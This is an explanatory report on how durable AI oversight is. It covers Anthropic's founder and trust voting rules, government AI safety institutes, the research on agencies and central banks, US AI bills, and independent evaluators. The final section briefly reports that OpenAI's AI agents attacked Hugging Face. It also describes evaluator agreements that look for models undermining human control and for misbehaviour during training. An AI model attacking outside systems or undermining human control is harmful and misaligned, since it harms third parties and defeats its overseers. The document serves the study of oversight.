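The founders' company, Founder LLC, belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the group leaves out Ben Mann. Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, so helping to start the company was evidently not enough to get a share of the vote.

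A majority of the members decides how to cast the Class F vote. Members leave the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report based on an early copy of the prospectus. The definition of cause matters because, if the trust's directors could apply it freely, they could dismiss five founders and end the founders' vote.

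The limit on how many shares founders can sell is generous. Lichtenberg reports that they can keep their say after giving away 98 percent. Each owns about 240 million shares, so a founder would need to keep roughly 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. That is a tiny part of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a board candidate. If 70 percent of the Class A votes favour the candidate, 70 percent of the Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins with 70 percent overall.

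This rule prevents the kind of deadlock that the Linux succession plan has no way to resolve. But it also lets half of the founders send a decision to investors by refusing to compromise. For example, founders who wanted to sell the company might not need to persuade their colleagues if they expected investors to support a sale.

### From seven founders to two

The trustees elect four directors however many founders leave. The founders' departures change who elects the other three, and may change who can overrule the trust. The table assumes that a majority means a majority of the founders still in the group, and that nobody replaces those who leave. Its last column follows Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

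| Founders left | Who elects the three other directors | Who could overrule the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Any four founders | Four founders, with the employees |
| Six | Any four founders, or the public if they split 3–3 | Four founders, with the employees |
| Five | Any three founders | Three founders, with the employees |
| Four | Any three founders, or the public if they split 2–2 | Three founders, with the employees |
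| Three | Any two founders | Two founders, with the employees |
| Two, for the first 90 days | Both founders, or the public if they disagree | Both founders, with the employees |
| Two, after 90 days | The public and other Class A shareholders | Whoever the trust agreement allows |

The first departure makes a simple tie possible but doesn't change the number of founders needed for control. The second rules out a simple tie but reduces that number to three, and by the fourth departure it is two.

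Control depends on which founders leave, as well as how many. If the Amodeis are among the last four founders, they can together force a tie and send any question to the public. If they are among the last three, they control the vote. A few departures could therefore leave one family with most of the founders' power, although Reuters described Anthropic's plan as spreading power among a group, in contrast to Elon Musk's control of SpaceX.

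The last three founders together have as many votes as the original seven, so the structure concentrates power just before it ends. A group of three is much less likely than a group of seven to correct one founder's bad judgement. Anthropic could instead have reduced the Class F vote with each departure, for example by a seventh each time.

It could take a long time for only two founders to remain. Suppose each founder has a 5 percent chance of leaving each year. On average, the first departure would take about 1 / (7 × 0.05), or 2.9 years, the second another 1 / (6 × 0.05), or 3.3 years, and so on. The five departures needed to leave two founders would take about 22 years. At 10 percent a year, they would take about 11. The founders have been unusually loyal, since all seven were still at Anthropic more than five years after starting it.

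### After the founders' vote ends

KSL reports that once the Class F share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. If each group contains one of the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect, ordinary shareholders will need three annual elections to replace all three, and even then the trust's directors would have a majority.

Many companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. Most large American companies now elect every director each year so that investors can respond faster. Anthropic's founders can do without staggered terms for now because their 50.1 percent already stops a takeover, and the terms become staggered when the founders lose that majority.

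Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This seems broadly right. The trust will elect no more directors than it does now, but no other group will then have a guaranteed majority of the shareholder vote, and the trust's directors may be choosing chief executives who lack a founder's personal authority.

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the trust losing it. If someone with no commitment to the mission gets the share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weak because the new owner could pick directors who interpret the purpose loosely, but it would give shareholders some grounds for a lawsuit.

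The charities that receive the founders' shares could also become more important. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charitable shareholders have given the chief executive irrevocable authority to vote their shares. This matters little while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. If other charities made similar arrangements, a chief executive could control a large block of votes after the founders' majority ended, without owning the shares.

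### How successors would change the result

Lichtenberg says Class F ends when fewer than three of the seven founders remain, but Ya Libnan's report, based on the earlier copy, counts "co-founders or their successors". If a successor can take a departing founder's place, the vote could last much longer than the table suggests.

Suppose each of the seven founders names one successor. The successors would fill the first seven vacancies, so the group would not shrink until the eighth departure and would reach two members at the twelfth. The vote would then survive 11 departures instead of four. More generally, if the founders name *k* successors in total and all of them join, the vote starts to end at departure number 5 + *k*.

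If each person had a 5 percent chance of leaving each year, seven successors would extend the average life of the founders' vote from about 22 years to about 42. If successors could name their own successors, the vote might last indefinitely.

The succession rules would also affect who holds power in the meantime. If each departing founder were replaced, the Amodeis would still have two of seven votes after four other founders had left, instead of two of three. Successors prevent power from concentrating in a few hands, but they also prolong a special vote that was justified by the character of its original holders. In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", an argument that applies less well to people they pick later.

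Outsiders could judge this only if the successors' names, and any order of priority among them, were public. Reuters named no successors. A private list avoids the jealousy that comes with a public heir and lets founders change their minds. But investors and the trust would learn who had gained a share of the controlling vote only when a founder left, perhaps during a crisis.

Anthropic's rule ties the end of the special vote to founders' departures, so it resembles the event-based sunsets that the legal scholars Fisch and Solomon prefer. If a successor could inherit a founder's place, a founder's exit would no longer weaken the vote, and the resemblance would disappear. Requiring the vote to end by a fixed date, with or without successors, would solve this problem.

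### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Whether the trust is a real check on the founders depends on whether Mowshowitz's claim is true. The prospectus offers some support for it. On the cover, Anthropic states that employees' Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters", which would be consistent with a special role in decisions about the trust. It also states that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

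But the cover doesn't list the limited matters or give the majority that employees would need. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but neither statement shows that a vote by founders and employees would be enough. The binding terms are in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.1 in October.

If that is right, Anthropic has given legal power to the kind of alliance between founders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The two groups could settle a similar dispute with Anthropic's trust by voting. This might be better than a mass resignation, because a vote has fixed rules and a result that everyone can see. The prospect of a vote would also make the trustees reluctant to start a dispute they expected to lose.

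Employees might not always back the founders. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they could refuse to weaken the trust if they thought the founders had abandoned safety. But they also own shares in the company or hope to, and the founders are their bosses. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This stops rivals from gaining influence through former staff, but it also takes influence away from people who leave for another AI company in protest.

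If overruling the trust requires the founders' vote, the power to overrule it might disappear when that vote ends, leaving nobody able to correct a trust that had strayed from its purpose. Or the power might pass to ordinary shareholders, who would probably care more about profit than the founders do. Neither outcome is obviously better, but the second would let investors remove the trust just when it had become the main safeguard for Anthropic's mission.

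A check held by founders and staff would also reduce what the legal scholars Fried and Reiter call Ben & Jerry's risk, without giving outside investors control. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses the prospectus with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita and treats the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance. That description is still fair, because no trust of this kind has had to restrain the management of a company this large.

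### The case for leaving the founders in charge

Anthropic argues that people who understand and believe in its mission should be able to resist investors who want faster growth. It can point to costly decisions such as restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

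The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, their incentive to put profit first. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so the fifth they may keep is worth about $4 billion. A higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they support.

Investors who bought shares in November had fair warning, because the prospectus describes the founders' powers on its first page. Earlier investors had a say. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked shareholders to approve the new class of shares. But the public, whose safety is the reason for having the trust, had no vote on the new class.

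The studies of founder shares suggest that founders' special powers become harder to justify over time, at least from an investor's point of view. Anthropic's structure does little to reflect this, since the founders' vote can last for decades if enough of them stay.

### Critics of the trust

Critics doubt that the trustees are independent, that they know enough about AI safety, and that they would use their powers.

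Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Because trustees elect their own successors, the founders indirectly influenced every later appointment. The company's defence is that somebody had to make the first appointments, and that trustees hold no shares and are independent of management. Four of the first five have since left, which has weakened the founders' influence but doesn't prove that their successors are any more willing to disagree with management.

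The trustees' expertise is a more serious concern. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are supposed to have expertise in. Christiano had worked on AI safety for years, but the four trustees in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for work on the dangers Anthropic was founded to reduce, though Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis and Stubbs advises the US government on scientific questions related to national security.

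This could be an early case of the drift common in self-perpetuating boards, or a deliberate choice. Technical experts often have conflicts of interest, as Christiano's departure showed, and the trust can hire advisers. It mainly needs to choose good directors, who don't all have to be scientists. But trustees who can't judge a safety argument themselves will depend on the company's staff or on outside evaluators such as METR.

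The trust's power is also largely untested, because it has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management. The two sides may agree, they may settle disputes in private, or the trustees may rarely insist on their objections. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop company decisions. The trust's power comes mainly from the board majority, and the directors it appoints still decide for themselves whether to block something.

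Better reporting would help outsiders tell these explanations apart. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", but Anthropic made the assessment itself. A separate report by the trustees, listing the advance notices they had received and any objections they had raised, would be more useful.

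### What remains secret

Outsiders couldn't read the agreement that governs the trust until October 2026. Early that month, loops complained that this agreement and a voting agreement the trust appeared to be party to were both secret, and that the voting agreement might bind the trust's choice of directors. Three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits also lists a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement.

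Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, as the law allows for confidential terms that aren't material to investors. The missing details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which loans convert into shares.

These gaps affect oversight as well as investment. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model, they would have to consider whether Anthropic would then miss a target and lose money it needed for chips. The directors can presumably see the figures, but outsiders can't tell how much a delay would cost or how much pressure the directors would face to avoid one.

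## Are government AI safety institutes less dependent on individuals?

A government institute should cope with a change of leader better than a company's trust does, because it has no shareholders and taxpayers pay its salaries. The British and American institutes have each had at least three heads since 2023, and both still exist. But governments set them up without passing a law, and later governments have changed their names, priorities and chains of command just as easily. The European Union's AI Office is better protected because a law defines most of its tasks.

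| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre, now called CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Government decision, 2023 | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | European Commission decision, 2024, with tasks set by the EU's AI Act |
| First head | Oliver Ilott | Elizabeth Kelly | Lucilla Sioli |
| Who appoints the head | The government | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Money | A department's budget, after an initial £100 million for its predecessor | Its parent agency's budget, with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | The Commission's budget |
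| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission, since August 2026 |

### Britain: new governments, familiar people

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. By August 2026, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and the government had scrapped the institute's parent department, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, carried on, though its website still describes it as a directorate of the old department.

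The people running the institute have changed less than the governments. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had led the setting up of the institute as Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He left that job when Labour took office, and Labour brought him back as a part-time civil servant in March 2026, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was head of safety at the original taskforce, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

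Even those who left the institute's top jobs stayed at the institute or elsewhere in government. Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within the parent department (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). He now runs an AI taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, who helped build the institute's research teams, stepped back as chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons but became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

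A Labour government wanted a Conservative adviser to run the institute, which is a good sign. But the founding group still supplies most of the leaders, so this is not yet a founder exit. The best evidence that the institute can work without that group is the period under Adam Beaumont, an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute credits him with guiding it through rapid growth, but employers usually praise departing directors.

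The purpose of the UK's AI Safety Institute was easier to change than its staff. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes a new emphasis on national security and crime, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the chair, Ian Hogarth, saying that the focus had been on security from the start, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was disappointed. Kyle announced the change openly, so it wasn't mission drift, but he didn't need a vote in Parliament to make it.

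The institute also depends on people it cannot appoint. It has no power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts how the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Starting in September 2026, the institute lost access for 17 days, and a different director in London would not have changed that.

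In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any statutory right to examine models or any power to stop a release.

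For now, the institute relies on persuasion. On 29 November, its leaders wrote an open letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham has committed to pushing for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. That is considerable influence for a body without legal powers, but a less sympathetic prime minister could ignore the next letter.

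### America: one centre, three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. She left a year later, soon after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

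*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new name as a shift of emphasis away from safety. Testing continued under the new name. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, and in September 2025 both described continuing joint work with the renamed centre. Like the British institute, it tested models only when their developers agreed, and Trump's later order on reviewing new models also left participation voluntary.

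The centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months without giving a reason (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). Arvind Raman then became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He was already director of the whole agency, NIST, which had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026).

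On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's place in the government is also shifting, although on paper it remains part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two officials whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta,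 2026) says that in October Trump gave the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, a separate task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

There is a reasonable case for moving testers closer to the president. A White House official complained to The Information about coordination problems, and test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports a more worrying change, that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre has a new name and a temporary head, and without published work outsiders have little to judge it by except their opinion of the people in charge.

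### Why is a law harder to undo than a decision?

If a minister can create an institute by announcement, the next minister can usually rename, merge or close it the same way, without anyone else's agreement. If the institute is set up by law, changing that law in the United States takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. Senators who oppose the change can often raise the requirement in their chamber to 60 votes out of 100. The institute's supporters therefore need to block the change at only one of these stages.

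A law protects an institute less in Britain, because the government normally controls the House of Commons and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. But if a law set the AI Security Institute's purpose, a minister who wanted to narrow it would still have to defend the change in debate over several months, which Kyle did not have to do.

The EU AI Office combines the two arrangements. The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and can reorganise it, move its staff or replace its head. But the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models and assigns the work to the Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Removing those powers would require agreement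 from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

The Office's political leadership changed early, when Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had championed the Act, resigned in September 2024, six weeks after it came into force. The Office's legal tasks stayed the same because they did not depend on him. But the Office is not independent of the Commission, and its staff answer to commissioners who also want European AI companies to grow, which could affect how hard it pursues those tasks.

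A law also can't guarantee that an agency will keep working. Congress established the US Agency for International Development as a separate agency by law in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved what was left to the State Department, without Congress repealing the law.

### How often do American agencies close?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 American government agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never died, but Kaufman's method left out agencies that had closed young, before he started counting.

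David Lewis (2002) avoided this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* by following American agencies from their creation. Of those created between 1946 and 1997, 62 percent had closed by the end of the period. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes. An agency was more likely to close when people who had opposed it or did not share its creators' aims came to power.

In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), Lewis found that agencies lasted longer if their designers had insulated them from the president. Insulated agencies tend to be outside the White House and the cabinet departments. Many have a board instead of a single head, with fixed terms for members or limits on how many can belong to one party.

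Some of this durability may come from political support for an agency rather than from its design. Congress works hardest to insulate the agencies it cares about, and it would probably have defended those agencies anyway. Even so, CAISI has none of these protections. It sits in a cabinet department, has a single head with no fixed term, and was not established by law.

Lewis's figures, like most of the research on founders, measure survival, so they don't capture what has happened to the American AI institute. It is still open, but its name, its emphasis and, in effect, its boss have changed. An overseer's opponents often gain more by redirecting it than by closing it, because redirection attracts less attention and leaves them with a useful staff.

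### What central banks show about independence on paper

Economists have studied a similar gap between law and practice in central banks for decades. A body's formal independence is the freedom from interference that the rules give it, and its actual independence is how much it has in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) measures both, using data on up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989.

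The measure of formal independence was based on sixteen features of each central bank's legal charter, each scored from zero to one. The features covered the governor's appointment and dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government. A governor with a term of more than eight years scored one, while a governor who served at the appointer's discretion scored zero. The heads of the British and American AI institutes would score zero on that item.

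One of their measures of actual independence was the turnover rate of governors:

turnover rate = number of changes of governor ÷ number of years

A central bank that changed its governor 10 times in 40 years has a turnover rate of 0.25, so its governors stay four years on average. Cukierman and colleagues considered a rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 a warning sign, because governors then typically leave at least as often as governments do. Argentina had the highest rate, 0.93, or about 37 changes in 40 years. Iceland's rate was only 0.03.

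Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence explained little, but countries that replaced their central bank governors more often had higher inflation. The likely reason is that a charter predicts behaviour only where governments generally follow the law.

The turnover rate has weaknesses. Cukierman and colleagues noted that a governor can stay in office for decades by doing whatever the finance minister wants. Causation can also run the other way. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, found evidence that governments sack governors when inflation is high.

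Turnover at the AI institutes is alarming by this measure. The American centre lost three permanent directors in the 2.8 years from February 2024 to early December 2026, or about 1.1 a year, which is higher than Argentina's rate. The British institute changed its director twice in about 3.1 years, or 0.65 times a year. These periods are so short that one resignation more or less would change either rate a lot. The two British changes were a promotion and the end of an interim appointment, so the British rate probably exaggerates the political pressure.

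*Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) suggests a more specific measure, the share of political changes that are followed by a new governor within six months. Britain has had two new prime ministers since the institute opened. Ilott stayed well beyond the first change, and Beaumont left within weeks of the second. The United States has had one new president, and Kelly left within weeks. These are too few cases to prove anything yet, but anyone can update the count after each election without access to confidential files.

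### Can Congress protect a regulator from dismissal?

For most of the past century, American law strongly protected members of some government boards from being dismissed by the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave members of many other boards similar protection.

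The Court has since narrowed this protection. In *Seila Law* (2020), it decided that Congress could not give such protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because one person with so much executive power has to answer to the president. The decision left the protection in place for multi-member commissions like the FTC.

In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without alleging any misconduct, and she sued. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Three of the nine justices dissented. In another dismissal case that May, the Court had suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator would not have that history.

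Anyone designing an American AI regulator should therefore assume that a president will be able to dismiss its leaders over a policy disagreement. *Seila Law* clearly rules out removal protection for a single director, and a commission can't safely rely on having it. Staggered terms would still spread out scheduled vacancies, but they do little to slow a president who can dismiss commissioners at will.

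Congress has other tools that do not depend on keeping a particular person in office:

- It can require the regulator to publish its test results by a fixed date. When CAISSI stopped publishing, it broke no such duty.
- It can have the results sent to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so that a new director cannot quietly bury them.
- It can make the head's appointment subject to Senate confirmation. Federal law then generally limits how long an acting head can serve, though confirmation fights also leave posts empty.
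- It can fund the regulator through fixed fees for several years at a time, instead of leaving the amount to each year's budget.

Under these rules, a president can still dismiss a director who publishes bad news about a favoured company, but the news would come out and the next director would have the same duty to publish.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

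| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What happens if the regulator is weak or leaderless |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Much depends on how its leaders use their discretion |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Releases wait, or officials approve them without much scrutiny |
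| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | Injured people can still sue |

The three have the same weakness on appointments. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so a regulator in the Commerce Department would start with the same political superiors as CAISI. A law would make the regulator harder to abolish, but it would still be inside a department, and Lewis found that agencies outside departments tended to last longer. Under the bills, however, the regulator could draw on the many government AI testers the department already employs, while a new independent agency would have to recruit its own.

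Funding from fees could make up for some of this. The US Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, covers its costs with fees from applicants, although Congress still has to approve the spending. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way. The fee should be fixed in law, because a regulator that had to negotiate it with a handful of large companies would have a reason to keep them happy.

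The MONITOR Act does most to protect the regulator's work from neglect. If a company needs approval before a release, an empty office delays its product, so the company has a strong interest in getting the office staffed. If the government merely has the power to block a release, all releases go ahead while the office is empty. However, companies facing a long queue will lobby for quick approvals, and a president who wants the same can appoint someone who will grant them.

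The SAFE AI Act relies least on one official, since courts would enforce liability whoever ran the regulator. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it passed into law in mid-2027, the regulator would begin its main work around the start of 2029, as a new president took office. Lewis's findings suggest that this is a dangerous time for a young agency.

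None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is probably the most useful protection they share, because a president who appoints a passive federal regulator cannot dismiss a state attorney general.

### Does insulation weaken democracy?

Every protection described here makes it harder for voters to change what an overseer does. If people elect a government that promises faster AI development, unelected officials should not be able to obstruct it for years. This is close to the argument for letting presidents dismiss commissioners, and it is also relevant outside the United States. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants much stronger AI law, also insists that a government "accountable to Parliament" must decide what risks society should accept.

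Central banks offer a partial answer. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, and specialists at the Bank of England decide what interest rate will meet it. The public can see whether they succeeded, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter.

An AI law could divide the work in a similar way. Parliament or Congress would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would test models and publish its findings. A minister could still allow a release against the institute's advice, but would have to give written reasons, so voters would know whom to blame. Voters have less control when a minister can shape the findings before they are published, because the minister can then make a dangerous decision look safe.

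The division is less clean for AI than for inflation. Statisticians publish one inflation figure that most people accept, whereas testing a model involves value judgements as well as skill. An insulated institute could also drift towards the views of the companies it works with every day, with no minister able to stop it. So the institute should control its testing and publishing, but not its purpose, its budget or the level of risk it tests against. Elected politicians should set those in public and have to pass a law to change them.

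## How much do independent AI evaluators depend on a few people and their clients?

Independent evaluators depend heavily on a few people and on their clients. No minister can rename or merge them, but no law gives them a right to examine a company's models, so they need the developer's permission. Most are small, and many of their leaders have worked for or have close ties to the companies they evaluate. The best evidence on how to reduce this dependence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them.

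### The main evaluators

| Evaluator | Founders | Legal form | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes | Nonprofit | Donations |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues | Began as a project of a charity, Rethink Priorities | Fees from organisations it works for, and grants |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann | Nonprofit | Donations |
| Goodfire | Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath | For-profit company | Investors and clients |

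METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and became independent in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a large amount of free model access that these companies normally sell.

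METR's founder, Barnes, has not yet left. In April 2024, Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research, but a later Longterm Wiki profile lists Barnes as chief executive again.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

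An evaluator that avoids AI companies' money can still depend on one donor. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, received about $26 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

### Scarce expertise or weak independence?

Christiano founded the centre where METR began. He has also worked at OpenAI, served as an Anthropic trustee, led safety work at the US government's institute and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes also used to work at OpenAI, as did Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who helped build the British institute's research teams.

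METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers such ties disqualifying. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

Gyges also describes METR's financial links to people connected with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the centre where METR began. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was another of Anthropic's first trustees.

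A more generous explanation for these moves is that very few people know how to test the most capable models, and most of them learned at the companies that build them. If evaluators couldn't hire anyone with that background, their staff would be easier to fool. Christiano and Matheny also took conflicts of interest seriously enough to give up their seats on Anthropic's trust to avoid them.

Both readings are probably right. Scarcity explains why the same names recur, but it doesn't make a friend's judgement more independent. Gyges offers no example of METR softening a finding, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. The ties may matter more in decisions that outsiders can't see, such as which concern to investigate when six weeks remain. Evaluators could reduce the problem by barring staff from assessing a company where they recently worked or where a close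 friend or partner works, and by publishing how many people each rule excluded.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors it. The argument gained force in the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access.

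Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November:

| Agreement | Scope | What the company can keep out of public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with employee-like access, assessing risk broadly | Some sensitive information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that undermine human control | Confidential information, and unconfirmed remarks by employees |
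| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

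According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, on more limited terms than METR's.

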